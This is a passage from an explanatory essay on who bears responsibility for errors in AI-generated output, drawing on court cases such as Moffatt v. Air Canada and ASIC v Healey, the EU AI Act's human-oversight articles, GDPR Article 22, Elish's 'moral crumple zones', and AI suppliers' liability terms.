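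Lawyers cannot pass this duty on to whoever did the drafting. Wilbur describes *Reddy v. Saroya*, in which a Canadian appeal court held a lawyer ultimately responsible for AI-generated citations in a document that an outside contractor had written. The rule is strict, but it is fair in one respect, because a lawyer can look up a case in minutes, has the training to read it, and has the authority to delete the citation.

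In both New York cases, the errors were found by opposing lawyers, who were paid to look for weaknesses. A revenue figure in a board report has no opposing side, so a company that adopts the lawyers' rule of holding the signer responsible also needs someone with a reason to find mistakes, such as an internal auditor who did not commission the report.

### A company answers for its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a customer who relied on the airline's AI chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him that he could book a full-price ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. In fact, the airline did not give this discount after travel. The chatbot's reply linked to the page with the correct policy.

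Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have opened the link and, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

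The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. But its reasoning matters for traceability because the answer included a correct, working link. A source that contradicts the answer does not shift responsibility to a customer who never opened it. Employees are in a different position because checking may be part of their job, but their employer is still responsible to people outside the business who receive the result.

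### Directors and accountants

Company directors may take advice, but they must make the decision themselves. In the United Kingdom, the Companies Act 2006 requires them to exercise independent judgement and reasonable care, skill and diligence. A director who votes to leave the Harlow Freight contract because the system recommends it, without considering whether the reasons are sound, risks breaching both duties. Neither duty requires the director to recalculate every figure.

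The 2011 Australian case *ASIC v Healey* shows when a user may be responsible for a wrong answer. The directors of the property group Centro had approved accounts that classified about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Management and the outside auditors had also missed the error. The court still found that the directors had breached their duties, because they knew about the debts and would have seen the problem if they had read the accounts carefully. By the same reasoning, a director who knows that only Harlow can serve the planned warehouse could not excuse a bad decision by saying that the AI system had left the warehouse out.

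Australian law presumes that a director's reliance on information is reasonable if the information came from a suitable employee, professional adviser, expert or fellow director, and the director assessed it independently and acted in good faith. An AI system is none of these, so a director who relied on its output alone probably could not use the presumption. An employee's report written with AI might qualify, but the director would still have to assess it.

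Accountants have more detailed rules. Under the international ethics code that Buttery describes, they should consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested a tool for the intended purpose, whether its input data are appropriate, and whether they can understand and explain how it works or consult someone who can. They should also consider whether their position in the company gives them access to this information. A junior accountant who cannot see a tool's test results therefore cannot easily vouch for its output, and has grounds under the code to say so.

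Such codes bind only members of the profession. After a resident of Newfoundland complained about Deloitte's staffing plan, the province's accounting regulator concluded that it could not investigate. Brake reports that the contract was with Deloitte Inc., the consulting company, which is not registered with the regulator. Deloitte LLP, the accounting firm, is registered but had no part in the work. Because both use the Deloitte name, a reader could easily have assumed that an accountant's duties applied to the plan.

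### Human oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between a system's builders and its users. Article 14 requires builders to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

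Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to follow its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and, where they control the input data, make sure the data are relevant and representative enough. This addresses part of Green's objection to policies that merely require a human in the loop, because an employer that gives a reviewer no power to reject the output does not comply. But neither article specifies how much time a reviewer must have for each case, and reviewers who know about automation bias can still be subject to it.

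Like the Act's logging rules, these duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists managing workers and pricing life and health insurance among the uses covered. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if someone significantly changes their design afterwards. Public authorities have separate rules. The duties do not cover most ordinary business questions.

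A weaker duty also covers ordinary business tools. Until July 2026, organisations had to ensure that staff who used AI knew enough about it. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge, such as role-specific training and internal guidance, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law permits it or the person has given explicit consent. If the bank relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

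A company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee click "approve". In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions and it only supplied scores. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. A reviewer who nearly always follows the system may therefore not count as a decision-maker. But the article protects individuals, so Harlow Freight, a company, could not use it to challenge the loss of its contract.

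### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish examines how people assign blame when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone is the part that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly protect the reputation of an automated system and its makers, by taking the blame for a failure the operator had little control over.

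One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had moved. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, who had acted on what the panel showed. Similarly, a citation that an AI system attaches without checking the source looks like a report on the evidence but shows only that the system wrote a citation.

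Suppose an analyst must approve 60 AI-generated figures a day, and checking one properly takes 15 minutes. The checks would take 15 hours, so she looks over each figure for a few minutes and approves nearly all of them. When a wrong one reaches the board, her name is beside it in the log. If the log records only approvals, she is easy to blame, but if it also records how many figures she had that day and whether she could open the query, anyone reading it can see that her employer gave her an impossible job.

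The lawyers and consultants in the cases above fit this description less well. Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers had training, an explicit rule and access to the law reports, and they could have checked whether a case existed without understanding the AI system. Deloitte's staff could have searched for Burton Crawford's books. Their employers share some of the blame, since the Big Four firms were urging staff to use AI to work faster, as The Irish Times notes. But under Elish's argument, people are less to blame the less they could have done to prevent the error, and these professionals could have done a great deal.

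### What suppliers accept

Suppliers' standard terms make the customer responsible for nearly all the checking. The table compares OpenAI and Anthropic terms in force in 2025. Large customers can negotiate different terms.

| Terms | What the customer must do | Usual limit on what the supplier pays |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals outside Europe | Evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, and not treat it as the only source of truth | 12 months' fees or US$100, whichever is more |
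| Anthropic, individuals | Confirm output independently before relying on it | Six months' fees or US$100, whichever is more |
| OpenAI, businesses | Evaluate whether output is accurate and suitable | 12 months' fees |
| Anthropic, businesses | Decide whether output suits the purpose and where it needs human review | 12 months' fees |

Microsoft's October 2025 terms for the consumer version of Copilot described the product as "for entertainment purposes only". The terms did not cover the version Microsoft sells to businesses, but they are hard to reconcile with advertising that presents such assistants as help with serious work.

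Both suppliers promise to cover business customers against certain claims that the service infringes someone else's copyright or other intellectual property, but they make no similar promise about wrong answers.

Suppose a company pays its AI supplier 12,000 euros a year and Harlow 1 million euros a year. It leaves Harlow because the AI system gave the exit fee as 5%, but the fee turns out to be 15%. The mistake costs the company 100,000 euros. Under the usual limit, it could recover at most 12,000 euros from the supplier, and probably nothing, because the supplier never promised that the answer would be right. New EU product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, would not help. They compensate individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, not companies for financial losses.

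A company in Air Canada's position therefore has to compensate a customer who believed the chatbot, and it cannot easily hold its supplier responsible because it agreed that checking the chatbot was its own job.

Suppliers have a reasonable argument for limiting their liability. They cannot know whether a customer will use a figure in a birthday speech or a loan application, and a supplier liable for every loss would have to charge everyone for the riskiest uses. The argument is much weaker for faults that only the supplier can see or repair, such as citations to pages the system never opened. A contract that requires the customer to check everything gives the supplier little financial reason to fix these faults.

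### Matching responsibility to control

The first argument for holding the user responsible is that the user knows what is at stake. The contracts manager knows what the decision is for, what an error would cost and that Harlow matters to the warehouse. If she could blame the system for any mistake, she would have less reason to open the amendment, and people affected by the decision would have nobody to question. The experiments with payment and feedback showed that people check more carefully when a correct answer benefits them.

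One argument for holding employers and suppliers responsible is that the user did not choose the system, set her own deadlines or decide which files it could search. Rewards and penalties can make her try harder, but she still cannot find a side letter that nobody has filed. Buyers of reports also share responsibility. In Medicine Hat News (2025), experts argue that governments must improve their oversight of contracts to ensure that the research they pay consultants for is authentic.

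In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. This principle helps to divide responsibility for wrong answers. Suppose 30 analysts each spend ten minutes a day checking that revenue figures exclude cancelled orders, for a total of 25 hours a week. One engineer could write the rule into the semantic layer in an afternoon, so the employer should bear the cost if the rule is missing. The manager should bear the cost of the misread exit fee if the answer links to the clause, because the manager can check it in a minute and no one else is better placed to do so.

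The manager is less responsible if her employer made that check difficult. If the link opened a 60-page document and she had two minutes to check it, much of the responsibility moves to whoever set the deadline. If she could not open the contract at all, her approval was a formality, and the executive who required it should answer for the result.
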